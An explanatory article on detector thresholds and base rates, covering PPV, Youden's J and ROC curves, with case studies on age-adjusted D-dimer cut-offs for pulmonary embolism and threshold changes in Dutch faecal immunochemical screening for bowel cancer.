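# Choosing operating thresholds for detectors that fire on nearly all inputs

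## Scores, thresholds, base rates and what constant firing means

A detector is any procedure that turns an input into a score and the score into a yes or no. Examples include a blood test for an infection, a program that scans network traffic for break-ins, and a classifier that checks a chatbot's conversations for signs of misuse. The score may be a concentration, a count, or a number between 0 and 1 from a neural network. The detector fires, or answers yes, when the score is above a chosen value called the operating threshold. The choice of threshold determines how many true cases the detector catches and how many false alarms people have to deal with.

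A detector that fires on nearly every input may be broken, but a good test would also do this in a ward where nearly every patient had the disease. So would a test whose scores rank patients well, if its threshold were below almost all of the scores. Telling these cases apart requires a few quantities, mostly from medical statistics, and some short algebra.

### The two-by-two table and the base rate

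Measuring a detector requires running it on inputs whose true status is already known. In medicine, that status comes from a gold standard. HealthKnowledge's *Statistical aspects of screening tests*, a public-health textbook chapter, describes this as a test that doctors regard as definitive but that may be too unpleasant or expensive for wide use. Each input then falls into one of four cells, depending on its true status and whether the detector fired.

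| | True case | Non-case |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | True positive | False positive |
| Detector stays silent | False negative | True negative |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases on which the detector fires. Doctors call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases on which the detector fires. It equals one minus the specificity. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so doubling the number of non-cases in the test set changes neither.

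The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of alarms that are true, calculated across the top row. The person answering an alarm usually wants to know this. Because PPV mixes the two columns, it depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that truly have the property (in medicine, the prevalence).

Write p for the base rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an input is a case, given that the detector has fired on it:

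P(case | fires) = P(fires | case) × P(case) / P(fires)

The first factor on the right is the TPR and the second is p. The detector can fire on a case or on a non-case, so P(fires) is the sum of p × TPR and (1 − p) × FPR. Putting these in,

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The formula is easier to believe with counts of people. Suppose a clinic gives 10,000 people a test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

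| Base rate | True cases | True alarms | False alarms | All alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |

The test is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1% it still catches nine cases in ten, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 healthy people. Those 990 false alarms outnumber the sick by about ten to one. A more accurate test has the same problem at a lower base rate. HealthKnowledge gives the example of an HIV antibody test with a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 0.1%, used on a million people. Its PPV is 99% at a base rate of 10% and 91% at 1%. Among blood donors, where about one in a thousand is infected, the test gives 999 true alarms and 999 false ones, a PPV of 50%.

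The same calculation is quicker in odds. The positive likelihood ratio is TPR divided by FPR, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. The test in the table has a ratio of 9, so an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9 to even at a base rate of 10%, and from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11 at a base rate of 1%. When the test does not fire, the odds are multiplied instead by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be very useful when it does not fire. Here the negative ratio is one ninth, so at a base rate of 1% a person who gets no alarm has about one chance in 900 of being ill.

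How far can the base rate drop before the PPV suffers badly? Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, plots PPV against base rate and locates the bend in the curve. In the notation above the bend lies at

p = (√(TPR × FPR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At that point the slope of the curve is 1, so below it each percentage-point drop in the base rate lowers the PPV by more than a point. For the test in the table, the bend comes at 25%. For a COVID-19 nasal swab test with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, Balayla puts it at 9.3%. The bend is a useful warning sign, but probably no more than that. At a base rate of 5%, well below the bend, the swab test's PPV is still 83%, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags.

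### What the firing rate reveals

The denominator of the PPV formula deserves a name of its own. It is the firing rate, the share of all inputs on which the detector fires, rightly or wrongly:

f = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Unlike the TPR and the FPR, the firing rate needs no labels. Anyone with a log of alarms can count it. And since PPV = p × TPR / f, and the TPR cannot exceed 1,

PPV ≤ p / f

The bound follows from simple counting. If a detector fires on 96 of 100 inputs and only 10 of the 100 are true cases, then at most 10 of the 96 alarms can be true, so the PPV cannot exceed 10.4%, however good the detector is. A rough estimate of the base rate is therefore enough to show that some detectors produce mostly false alarms, before anyone has labelled any alarms.

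A detector that fires on every input has a TPR, FPR and firing rate of 1, and its PPV equals the base rate. PPV also equals the base rate for any other detector whose TPR and FPR are equal. For example, a detector that fires on a coin toss flags a random sample of the inputs, so its alarms contain true cases at the base rate.

This matters when the test set holds mostly positives. On a set with 90% true cases, the detector that always fires has a PPV of 90% and a TPR of 100%. Its F1 score, a popular summary in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of those two, 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR), which is about 0.95. From these figures alone, the detector would look excellent. On the same set, a detector that does carry information, with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 10%, has a PPV of almost 99%, but its F1 is 0.91, lower than the constant detector's. Ranking by accuracy, the share of right answers,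 also puts the two in the wrong order, with 85.5% for the informative detector and 90% for the constant one.

People have known about this trap for a long time. In 1884 Finley proposed the proportion of correct answers as a measure of tornado forecasts. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, recounts that a contemporary, Gilbert, pointed out a year later that a forecaster with no ability to discriminate could score as high as the base rate, or as one minus the base rate, by chance. (Tornadoes are rare, so there the empty strategy is never to forecast one. With a test set full of positives it is always to fire.)

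Youden's J, defined as TPR minus FPR, avoids the trap. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for any detector that fires at the same rate on cases and non-cases, whatever the base rate. The constant detector above scores 0 and the informative one scores 0.75. Youden suggested the index for medical tests in 1950, though the philosopher C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884.

What can a firing rate say about J? Rearranging the identity for f gives J = (TPR − f) / (1 − p), and since the TPR is at most 1,

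J ≤ (1 − f) / (1 − p)

Suppose a detector fires on 96% of inputs. If half the inputs are true cases, J cannot exceed 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08, because a detector that catches every case must also fire on 92% of the non-cases. If 96% of the inputs are true cases, the bound rises to 1, and the detector could be firing on every case and nothing else. But it could also be no better than an alarm that goes off at random 96% of the time, which would have the same firing rate and a PPV of 96%. A firing rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the base rate, and when the base rate is also high, a high PPV alone doesn't show that the detector is better than chance.

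A detector with a J of 0.08 can still be useful. If it catches every true case, the 4% of inputs on which it does not fire are all non-cases. Ruling out those inputs may be enough to justify using the detector if it avoids expensive investigations.

### The ROC curve

All of these rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises both TPR and FPR, because the detector catches more cases but also gives more false alarms. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold.

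Eight inputs are enough to draw an ROC curve. Suppose four true cases have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-cases have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector fires on two of the cases and none of the non-cases, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 50% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0%. At 0.55, TPR is 75% and FPR is 25%. At 0.35, they are 100% and 50%. At 0.1, the detector fires on all eight inputs, so both rates are 100%.

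The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, which is how *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it. The eight inputs form sixteen such pairs, and the case has the higher score in thirteen, so the AUROC is 0.81. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the property, the case has the higher score in half the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the curve runs along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. J is the height of the curve above that diagonal at a given threshold.

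Every ROC curve ends in the top right corner, where TPR and FPR are both 1, because any detector fires on everything if the threshold is low enough, however good or bad its scores are. A detector that always fires operates at that point, so you can't infer the rest of the curve from its yes-or-no answers. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced J to zero but left the AUROC at 0.81.

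Swets objects to measures like J because an index taken from a single point on the curve mixes up how well the scores discriminate with where someone has put the threshold. He grades the family to which J belongs a near-failing "D". That seems fair for J as a measure of the scores. But when a detector is already in service with a fixed threshold, J shows whether its current alarms carry any information, which the AUROC cannot show. The AUROC also leaves out the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms when cases are rare. Neither measure is enough to pick a threshold. The thresholds 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35 in the example all have a J of 0.5, and choosing among them requires knowing the base rate and how bad each kind of error is.

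The name "receiver operating characteristic" comes from radar. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a blog post that traces the early papers, finds the term first in 1953 reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on how to evaluate a receiver that must tell a signal from noise. Swets also credits the graph to those three. HealthKnowledge repeats the usual story that the method grew out of the work of radar operators in the Second World War, but the blog post finds no evidence that anyone used the curve during the war.

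### Three explanations of constant firing

When a detector fires on nearly everything, one of three things is usually going on.

A detector may fire on nearly all inputs because nearly all of them are true cases. If so, it is doing its job, and the high firing rate reflects the population. A high base rate in a random sample of inputs, labelled by someone who hasn't seen the detector's output, supports this explanation. That alone is not enough, because a useless detector that fires regardless of the input would have the same firing rate and PPV in this population. Tests must also show that the detector does not fire on known non-cases.

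The threshold may also be too low for scores that are otherwise good. In that case, the base rate in the labelled sample is well below the firing rate, and the detector fires on most non-cases, but non-cases still tend to score lower than cases. The AUROC is well above 0.5, and some higher threshold gives a J well above zero.

The remaining possibility is that the scores do not separate cases from non-cases at all. The AUROC is then close to 0.5, and J stays close to zero at every threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms, but the alarms that are left are no more likely to be true than the ones it removed.

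| Explanation | Base rate in a labelled random sample | FPR at the present threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all inputs are true cases | Close to the firing rate | Low | Well above 0.5 |
| Threshold too low, scores still rank inputs | Well below the firing rate | High | Well above 0.5 |
| Scores do not separate the classes | Anything | About the same as the TPR | About 0.5 |

Two detectors that both fire on nearly everything may differ greatly at higher thresholds. Suppose each is tested on 100 cases and 100 non-cases, and each fires on all the cases and 92 of the non-cases. Both then have a firing rate of 96% and a J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.08. At higher thresholds, one might fire on 90 cases and 10 non-cases, for a J of 0.8, while the other fires on 50 cases and 46 non-cases, for a J of 0.04. The standard error of that last figure is about 0.07,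 so it is indistinguishable from zero. The yes-or-no records from the original thresholds would not show this difference, so an organisation that stores only the alarms and discards the scores must rerun the inputs to find out whether the problem is the threshold or the detector.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the scores rank inputs well, moving the threshold is the right fix and takes almost no effort. If the scores carry no information, moving the threshold won't help, and the detector needs new training, new inputs or a replacement. If nearly all inputs really are cases, the threshold can stay, but a flag may add little information. At a base rate of 96%, a flag from a perfect detector raises the probability that an input is a case by only four percentage points.

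Two practical problems make this division less clear. First, a search over many thresholds on a small sample will nearly always find one with a positive J by luck, so the threshold that looks best needs a check on fresh inputs. Second, non-cases are scarce. At a base rate of 96%, a random sample of 200 inputs holds about eight of them, which is enough to tell a perfect detector from a constant one but far too few to tell an FPR of 20% from one of 40%. A control set of non-cases collected from elsewhere would supply more, but it can mislead in a way that the arithmetic so far does not capture.

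### Prevalence shift and spectrum shift

Everything above treats TPR and FPR as fixed properties of a detector at a given threshold. HealthKnowledge likewise states that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence, while the predictive values depend on it. This is correct for a prevalence shift, in which the proportion of cases changes but the characteristics of cases and non-cases stay the same. The target population, meaning the inputs on which the detector will be used, then differs from the test set only in its base rate, so putting the new base rate into the PPV formula gives the PPV for that population.

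In a spectrum shift, the kinds of cases or non-cases change, and TPR and FPR change with them. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978 in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. As Usher-Smith and colleagues summarise their observation, a clinical study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

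Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of both shifts at once. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One study tried the test on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. The study's base rate was 40%, which gives a PPV of 96%. The doctor knows that only about 10% of his own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. After correcting for the lower base rate, he expects 97 true and 27 false alarms per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 78%.

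A second study, in the general population with a base rate of 10%, found a TPR of only 72% and an FPR of 8%. Per 1,000 patients that makes 72 true alarms and 72 false ones, so the PPV is 50%. The fall in PPV from 96% to 78% is prevalence shift, which the doctor could calculate without a second study. The further fall to 50% is spectrum shift, which he could not have calculated from the first study because it included neither mildly infected patients nor uninfected ones with sore throats. Orthopaedic patients are easy to tell from people with a bad throat infection, but the non-cases that matter in general practice are hard negatives, meaning people who resemble true cases.

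Many conditions lie on a continuum, and doctors diagnose them using a threshold. For example, fasting glucose above 7.0 mmol/L counts as diabetes. Measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold, so TPR and FPR depend on how many people are close to it. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, a population with a single broad hump of values and a base rate of 20% gave a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5%. A population with the same base rate but two well-separated humps gave 98% and 1%. Those figures imply a PPV of 81% for the first population and 96% for the second.

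Real tests show effects of this kind, some of them large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure up to 140 and 3.8 in patients above it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which diagnostic accuracy came out 14 times higher in the studies whose patients had symptoms of rupture. (That is presumably a ratio of odds, since a sensitivity has no room to rise fourteenfold unless it starts out dreadful.)

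A change in the base rate often comes with a change in the TPR and FPR. When the simulated population of Usher-Smith and colleagues became healthier, the base rate fell, but the remaining cases were also closer to the threshold, so the TPR fell and the specificity rose. They argue that TPR and FPR are independent of prevalence only under conditions that rarely hold, such as when people either plainly have a disease or plainly lack it. The effects found in practice are smaller than this might suggest. In a review they cite of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity, with specificity falling by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. Still, moving a test from a 40% base rate to a 10% one is a change of thirty percentage points, and when cases are rare, even a small change in the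 FPR can have a large effect on the proportion of positives that are false.

For example, the 0.1% FPR of the HIV test described earlier came from testing 10,000 nuns who denied any risk factor for infection, ten of whom tested positive. It would be hard to find clearer non-cases. If the FPR among blood donors were 0.2% instead, which is one more false alarm per thousand uninfected donors, the share of alarms among donors that are true would drop from a half to a third.

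## D-dimer for blood clots: a test that is positive in most older patients

A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, usually after breaking loose from a vein in the leg. It can kill, and its most common symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. A CT scan of the lung arteries can confirm or rule out a clot in most cases, but it exposes the patient to radiation and to a contrast dye that can harm the kidneys. Doctors therefore often start with a blood test for D-dimer. D-dimer is one of the fragments that enter the blood when the body dissolves fibrin, the protein mesh that holds a clot together.

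The usual operating threshold is 500 µg/L. Nearly everyone with a fresh embolism exceeds it, but so do many people without one, because the body forms and dissolves fibrin for other reasons. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* lists age, cancer, pregnancy and inflammation among the things that raise D-dimer. The rise with age probably has several causes, including low-grade inflammation and weaker kidneys.

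### A detector for ruling out

*How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* puts the specificity of the test at about 40%, which means an FPR of 60%. If the TPR is 98%, the positive likelihood ratio is only 1.6, while the negative one is 0.05. At a base rate of 10%, a result above 500 raises the probability of embolism to 15%, which is far too low to justify treatment. A result below 500 lowers it to about 0.6%, which is low enough for the doctor to stop looking. This is why doctors use the 500 cut-off to exclude embolism and a scan to confirm it. The 10% base rate is, if anything, high, since Creager and colleagues (2026) say in the *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, from the American Heart Association and other medical societies, that fewer than one in ten patients evaluated for embolism has one.

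A detector used to rule out a condition needs different measures from one used to raise alarms. Its failure rate is the share of true cases among the inputs on which it does not fire, or p × (1 − TPR) / (1 − f), where p is the base rate and f the firing rate. Its efficiency is the share of inputs that it excludes, 1 − f. The guideline's accepted failure rate for embolism is 2%. A D-dimer test that fired on everyone would never miss a clot, so a hospital that counted only misses would see nothing wrong with it, even though its efficiency would be zero.

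The D-dimer test was positive in nearly all very old patients. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Van Es and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier study in which the test excluded embolism in 60% of patients under 40 but only 5% of those over 80. Doctors had to test about 20 patients over 80 to spare one a scan.

### A cut-off that rises with age

Righini and colleagues tested a cut-off that rises with age in the ADJUST-PE study. For patients aged 50 or older, the cut-off was their age times 10 µg/L, which gives 500 µg/L at 50 and 800 µg/L at 80. Younger patients kept the 500 µg/L cut-off. The formula came from earlier work on 1,712 patients, in which researchers drew a ROC curve for each age group and fitted a straight line through the best cut-offs.

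The study ran from 2010 to 2013 in 19 hospitals in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and enrolled 3,346 emergency patients, 19% of whom had an embolism. Doctors first estimated each patient's probability of embolism from a checklist of symptoms and history. Those with a high probability went straight to a scan. The other 2,898 had a D-dimer test. Those whose result was below the age-adjusted cut-off got neither a scan nor treatment for embolism, and the researchers followed them for three months to see who developed a clot.

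| Patients without a high clinical probability | Number | Excluded at 500 µg/L | Excluded at the age-adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 2,225 | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| 75 or over | 673 | 6.4% | 29.7% |
| All | 2,898 | 28.2% | 39.8% |

(The first row follows from the other two by subtraction.)

The patients who matter most for safety are those between the two cut-offs, since they would have had a scan under the old rule. Of the 331 who could be assessed, one had a clot within three months, a failure rate of 0.3% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%). That is no higher than the 0.5% among patients in whom a scan had ruled out embolism. Among patients aged 75 or over in whom the new cut-off ruled out embolism, none of the 195 with usable follow-up had a clot (interval 0% to 1.9%).

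Three months of follow-up is an imperfect gold standard. Seven of the 331 patients died, and only one had an autopsy. An expert committee attributed all seven deaths to causes other than embolism, such as end-stage lung disease and a massive haemorrhage. If embolism had killed the six patients without an autopsy, the failure rate would be 2.1%, slightly over the accepted limit, but the recorded causes make this seem very unlikely.

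D-dimer scores still ranked old patients well, so moving the threshold was the right fix. If the test carried no information after age 75, patients below any cut-off would have clots at the base rate. Even if that rate was only 10%, about 20 of the 195 should have had one, and none did. If we assume the same base rate and a TPR close to 1, Youden's J in this group rose from about 0.07 at the fixed cut-off to about 0.33 at the adjusted one.

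At 500 µg/L the test fired on 72% of all patients tested, which looks unremarkable for a rule-out test with low specificity. That figure averages a firing rate of 65% in younger patients and 94% in older ones. Among patients without clots, D-dimer levels were distributed differently in the two age groups. The cut-off split the younger patients into two sizeable groups but lay below nearly all the older patients' levels, and this difference can't be seen in the pooled specificity.

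Cancer, like age, makes a positive D-dimer more likely. *Diagnostic Approach for Venous Thromboembolism in Cancer Patients* describes a later analysis of ADJUST-PE in which only 9.9% of cancer patients had a D-dimer below 500. The age-adjusted cut-off doubled the share who tested negative to 19.7%, compared with 41.9% in patients without cancer. Adjusting for age evidently leaves most of the effect of cancer in place.

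### A cut-off that depends on the prior probability

Patients with the same D-dimer distribution may need different cut-offs if some were more likely to have a clot before the test. In *Simplified diagnostic management of suspected pulmonary embolism (the YEARS study)*, van der Hulle, Cheung and colleagues (2017) tested a rule based on this in 12 Dutch hospitals. The doctor checks whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, whether the patient is coughing up blood, and whether embolism is the most likely diagnosis. The cut-off is 1,000 µg/L if every answer is no and 500 µg/L otherwise.

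The answers split the 3,465 patients sharply. Embolism was present at the start in 3.2% of those with no items and in 23% of those with one or more. Bayes' theorem in odds form shows what this does to the cut-off. For a patient with a D-dimer value of d,

odds of embolism after the test = odds before the test × L(d)

where L(d) is the likelihood ratio of that value, meaning how common it is among patients with an embolism divided by how common it is among patients without one. L(d) increases with d, since high values are more typical of clots. If the doctor will accept a 2% risk, which is odds of 1 to 49, the test can exclude embolism as long as

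L(d) ≤ (1/49) / odds before the test

Lower odds before the test make the right-hand side larger, and a larger permitted L(d) means a higher permitted D-dimer.

| YEARS items | Base rate | Odds before the test | Largest L(d) for a 2% risk | Risk if L(d) is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 0.033 | 0.63 | 1.5% |
| One or more | 23% | 0.30 | 0.067 | 13% |

The 0.48 in the last column comes from a physicians' blog, JournalFeed's *One-Size-Fits-All PE Workup*, which gives it as the likelihood ratio for results under the 1,000 cut-off. For results from 1,000 to 1,499 it gives a ratio of 1, so such a result leaves the probability of a clot unchanged, at 3.2% for a patient with no items. On these figures, the 2% rule would put the cut-off for that group at about 1,000. The ratio of 0.48 presumably describes results fairly close to 1,000. Across all the patients with no items and a D-dimer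 under 1,000, van der Hulle and colleagues found four clots in about 1,300 people, or 0.3%, well below 1.5%.

The same formula covers the age adjustment. An 80-year-old without a clot often has a D-dimer of 700, so L(700) is lower at 80 than at 40. Age changes the likelihood ratio and the YEARS questions change the prior odds, but either can justify a higher cut-off.

YEARS spared 48% of patients a scan. The older rule, which combined a longer checklist called the Wells score with the fixed 500 cut-off, would have spared 34%. The Wells score with the age-adjusted cut-off would have spared 39%. Much of YEARS's gain over age adjustment came from patients under 50, whom the age formula doesn't help.

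Kearon and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability* (the PEGeD study), took clinical probability from the Wells score instead. Their rule excluded embolism in outpatients with a low probability if their D-dimer was under 1,000, and in those with a moderate probability if it was under 500. The rule reduced the share of patients who needed a scan from 51.9% to 34.3%. None of the 315 low-probability patients with a D-dimer between 500 and 999 had a clot at follow-up (upper confidence limit 1.2%).

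### What a threshold per group requires

The doctor must know the covariate before setting the cut-off, and the covariate shouldn't depend on the score. Age easily meets both conditions, as would prompt length for a text classifier. The three YEARS items may not meet the second, because doctors in the study could see the D-dimer result when they answered them, and a high value may well have led some to call embolism the most likely diagnosis. If so, the D-dimer result is counted twice, in the prior odds and again in the likelihood ratio, and part of the gap between 3.2% and 23% comes from doctors having seen it.

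Each group also needs enough non-cases to show how often the test fires on them, and enough follow-up to reveal the misses. This can require a large study. Righini and colleagues calculated that they had to recruit about 3,200 patients to obtain 240 in the band between the two cut-offs. Small groups give imprecise estimates. In YEARS, two of 61 cancer patients who skipped the scan had a clot, a failure rate of about 3% with a confidence interval of 0.9% to 11%. Because that interval includes both safe and dangerous failure rates, van der Hulle and colleagues leave the safety of YEARS in cancer patients undecided.

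### How many more clots the higher cut-offs miss

Raising the cut-off for a group of patients leaves the number of missed clots the same or increases it. The overall failure rate can obscure the size of any increase, because it combines the newly excluded patients with the many whom the old rule would also have excluded.

In YEARS, seven of the 1,629 patients who went without a scan and completed follow-up had clots, a low overall rate of 0.43%. Van der Hulle and colleagues list the D-dimer and Wells score of every missed case, so the misses can be divided according to whether the older rule would also have excluded embolism. The older rule would have excluded it in 1,174 patients, and YEARS excluded it in those patients and 477 more. Six of the seven misses were among the additional 477, a failure rate of about 1.3% (confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 2.7%), compared with one miss among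 the 1,174.

Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two were found only because a doctor ordered a scan against the protocol, and two were deaths of very ill patients in whom the committee could not exclude embolism. Still, four of the six had no YEARS items and D-dimers between 560 and 898, so all four would have had a scan under the 500 cut-off, and three under the age-adjusted cut-off. At least some of the extra misses are real, and whether 1.3% is acceptable depends on how one weighs them against 477 scans.

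Stals, Takada and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Safety and efficiency of diagnostic strategies for ruling out pulmonary embolism*, which pooled the records of 20,553 patients from 16 studies. Depending on the strategy, doctors could exclude embolism without a scan in 47% to 68% of patients under 40 and in 6% to 23% of those aged 80 or over. The adapted cut-offs were the most efficient but also had the highest predicted failure rates, 2% to 4% in the subgroups by sex, age, cancer and earlier clots. Stals and colleagues call the safety acceptable overall and favour the adapted cut-offs. They think their method may overstate the failures, because a clot found during follow-up may have formed after the first visit. Even so, 4% is well above the limit the guideline accepts.

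The 2% limit is too easy to meet when the base rate is low. Among YEARS patients with no items, sending everyone home without a blood test would have missed clots in 3.2%, which isn't far above the limit. In a group with a base rate under 2%, a test that sorted patients at random would be expected to meet it. PEGeD's clean record is partly due to its low base rate, since only 7.4% of its patients had a clot, compared with 19% in ADJUST-PE. Stals and colleagues mention recent data that suggest varying the limit with the base rate, which would fix this problem.

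ADJUST-PE and YEARS also lacked control groups. A later trial, *Effect of a Diagnostic Strategy Using an Elevated and Age-Adjusted D-Dimer*, had one. It randomised emergency departments, each of which used the age-adjusted cut-off alone for one period and combined it with the YEARS questions for another. According to Creager and colleagues, the combination had a low failure rate and needed fewer scans than the cut-off alone.

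Their 2026 guideline gives both the age-adjusted cut-off and YEARS a class 2a recommendation, one step below the strongest. It restricts the age-adjusted cut-off to patients whose clinical probability is under 50%, and notes that most of the studies left out people already on blood thinners. It warns that either strategy might miss embolisms where the disease is common. If 8% of a hospital's patients with no YEARS items had an embolism, instead of 3.2%, the odds formula gives a remaining risk of 4% after a D-dimer result with a likelihood ratio of 0.48.

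## Stool tests for bowel cancer: setting a threshold by cost and capacity

For D-dimer, a guideline set the tolerable failure rate at 2%, and researchers raised the cut-off about as far as that limit allowed. The problem is different for programmes that screen healthy people for bowel cancer, where each positive stool test leads to an unpleasant hospital examination. Hospitals can do only a limited number of these, and someone has to decide how many are justified to find one early cancer.

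The usual screening test is the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures traces of blood in stool, because tumours and large polyps often bleed. People take a sample at home and post it to a laboratory. The result is a continuous reading, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces (µg/g). The screening programme invites anyone whose reading is above the threshold to have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and can remove polyps. The procedure occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel wall. Because the laboratory records a number, a programme can change its threshold without changing the test.

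### The first year of the Dutch programme

The Netherlands began national screening in 2014 with a threshold of 15 µg/g, taken from pilot studies. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. Positive predictive value (PPV) here is the share of colonoscopies that found cancer or an advanced adenoma, a polyp whose size or structure makes it more likely to turn into cancer.

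| | Expected at 15 µg/g | Observed at 15 µg/g | Observed at 47 µg/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| PPV | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screened | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 screened | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

(The observed figures are adjusted for age.)

Participation was also higher than planned, at 71% of those invited instead of 60%. Together, the two differences led to about 76 positive tests per thousand invitations, twice the 38 that planners had expected. Waiting times grew, and the country had no spare colonoscopy capacity.

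The test must also have been firing on more of the non-cases, because a higher base rate alone would have raised the PPV, and the PPV fell. The programme had invited unusually old people in the first months, but adjusting for age only brings the firing rate down from 12.2% to 10.6%. The programme had also bought a different brand of test from the one in the pilots. A later trial found that the two brands performed equally, but both fired more often than in the previous round of screening, perhaps because the manufacturers had changed the fluid in the sample tube. If so, 15 µg/g in 2014 was a laxer threshold than 15 µg/g in the pilots.

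In July 2014 the programme raised the threshold to 47 µg/g. It had considered postponing screening for some age groups or dropping the oldest, but a decision analysis found that raising the threshold would prevent more deaths than either option. False alarms fell by about half.

Comparing the two halves of the year mixes the effect of the threshold with differences between the people screened, so Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues also applied a threshold of 47 to the first-half results. It would have cut positive tests by 41%, but missed 132 of the 911 cancers and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas. Their percentages imply that roughly 5,100 colonoscopies followed readings between 15 and 47. About 29% of those found a cancer or an advanced adenoma, compared with 50% of the colonoscopies that followed higher readings. The decision to raise the threshold depends on the 29%, because people with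 higher readings have a colonoscopy either way.

### From costs to a point on the ROC curve

Let B be the benefit of detecting a true case instead of missing it, and C the cost of a false alarm, both in the same unit. With a base rate p, the average gain per person screened is

gain = p × TPR × B − (1 − p) × FPR × C

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a little to the TPR and a little to the FPR. The change is worthwhile as long as

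p × B × (rise in TPR) > (1 − p) × C × (rise in FPR)

The rise in TPR divided by the rise in FPR is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at the bottom left, where the threshold is strict, and flattens towards the top right. The threshold should therefore come down until

slope = [(1 − p) / p] × [C / B]

Beyond that point, each further detection costs more in false alarms than it is worth.

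The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005), an appendix to a report on screening people exposed to radiation, works through an example. Early detection of a slow-growing cancer lengthens the patient's life by half a year. A false alarm shortens it by 0.05 years, because many of the people screened have lung disease that makes surgery risky. At a base rate of 10%, the best slope is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. On the example's curve, the point with that slope has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 17%. At a base rate of 1%, the best slope is 9.9, which moves the best point to a TPR of 42% and an FPR of 1%.

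A tally for 10,000 people shows how much the choice matters.

| Base rate | Operating point | Cases detected | False alarms | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | TPR 80%, FPR 17% | 800 | 1,530 | 324 |
| 10% | TPR 42%, FPR 1% | 420 | 90 | 206 |
| 1% | TPR 80%, FPR 17% | 80 | 1,683 | −44 |
| 1% | TPR 42%, FPR 1% | 42 | 99 | 16 |

Using the 10% population's threshold in the 1% population would do more harm than not screening at all. The strict threshold is better there, even though it misses more than half the cancers.

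The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is also the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that threshold, the quantity written as L(d) for D-dimer. Multiplying it by the odds before the test gives the odds that a person right at the threshold is a case, and under the slope rule those odds always come out at C / B. In the example they are 0.1, a probability of about 9%, at both base rates. So the rule amounts to firing whenever the probability of a true case exceeds

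q = C / (B + C)

which one can call the acting probability. The 2% risk limit for embolism was an acting probability too, though the guideline stated it directly instead of deriving it from costs.

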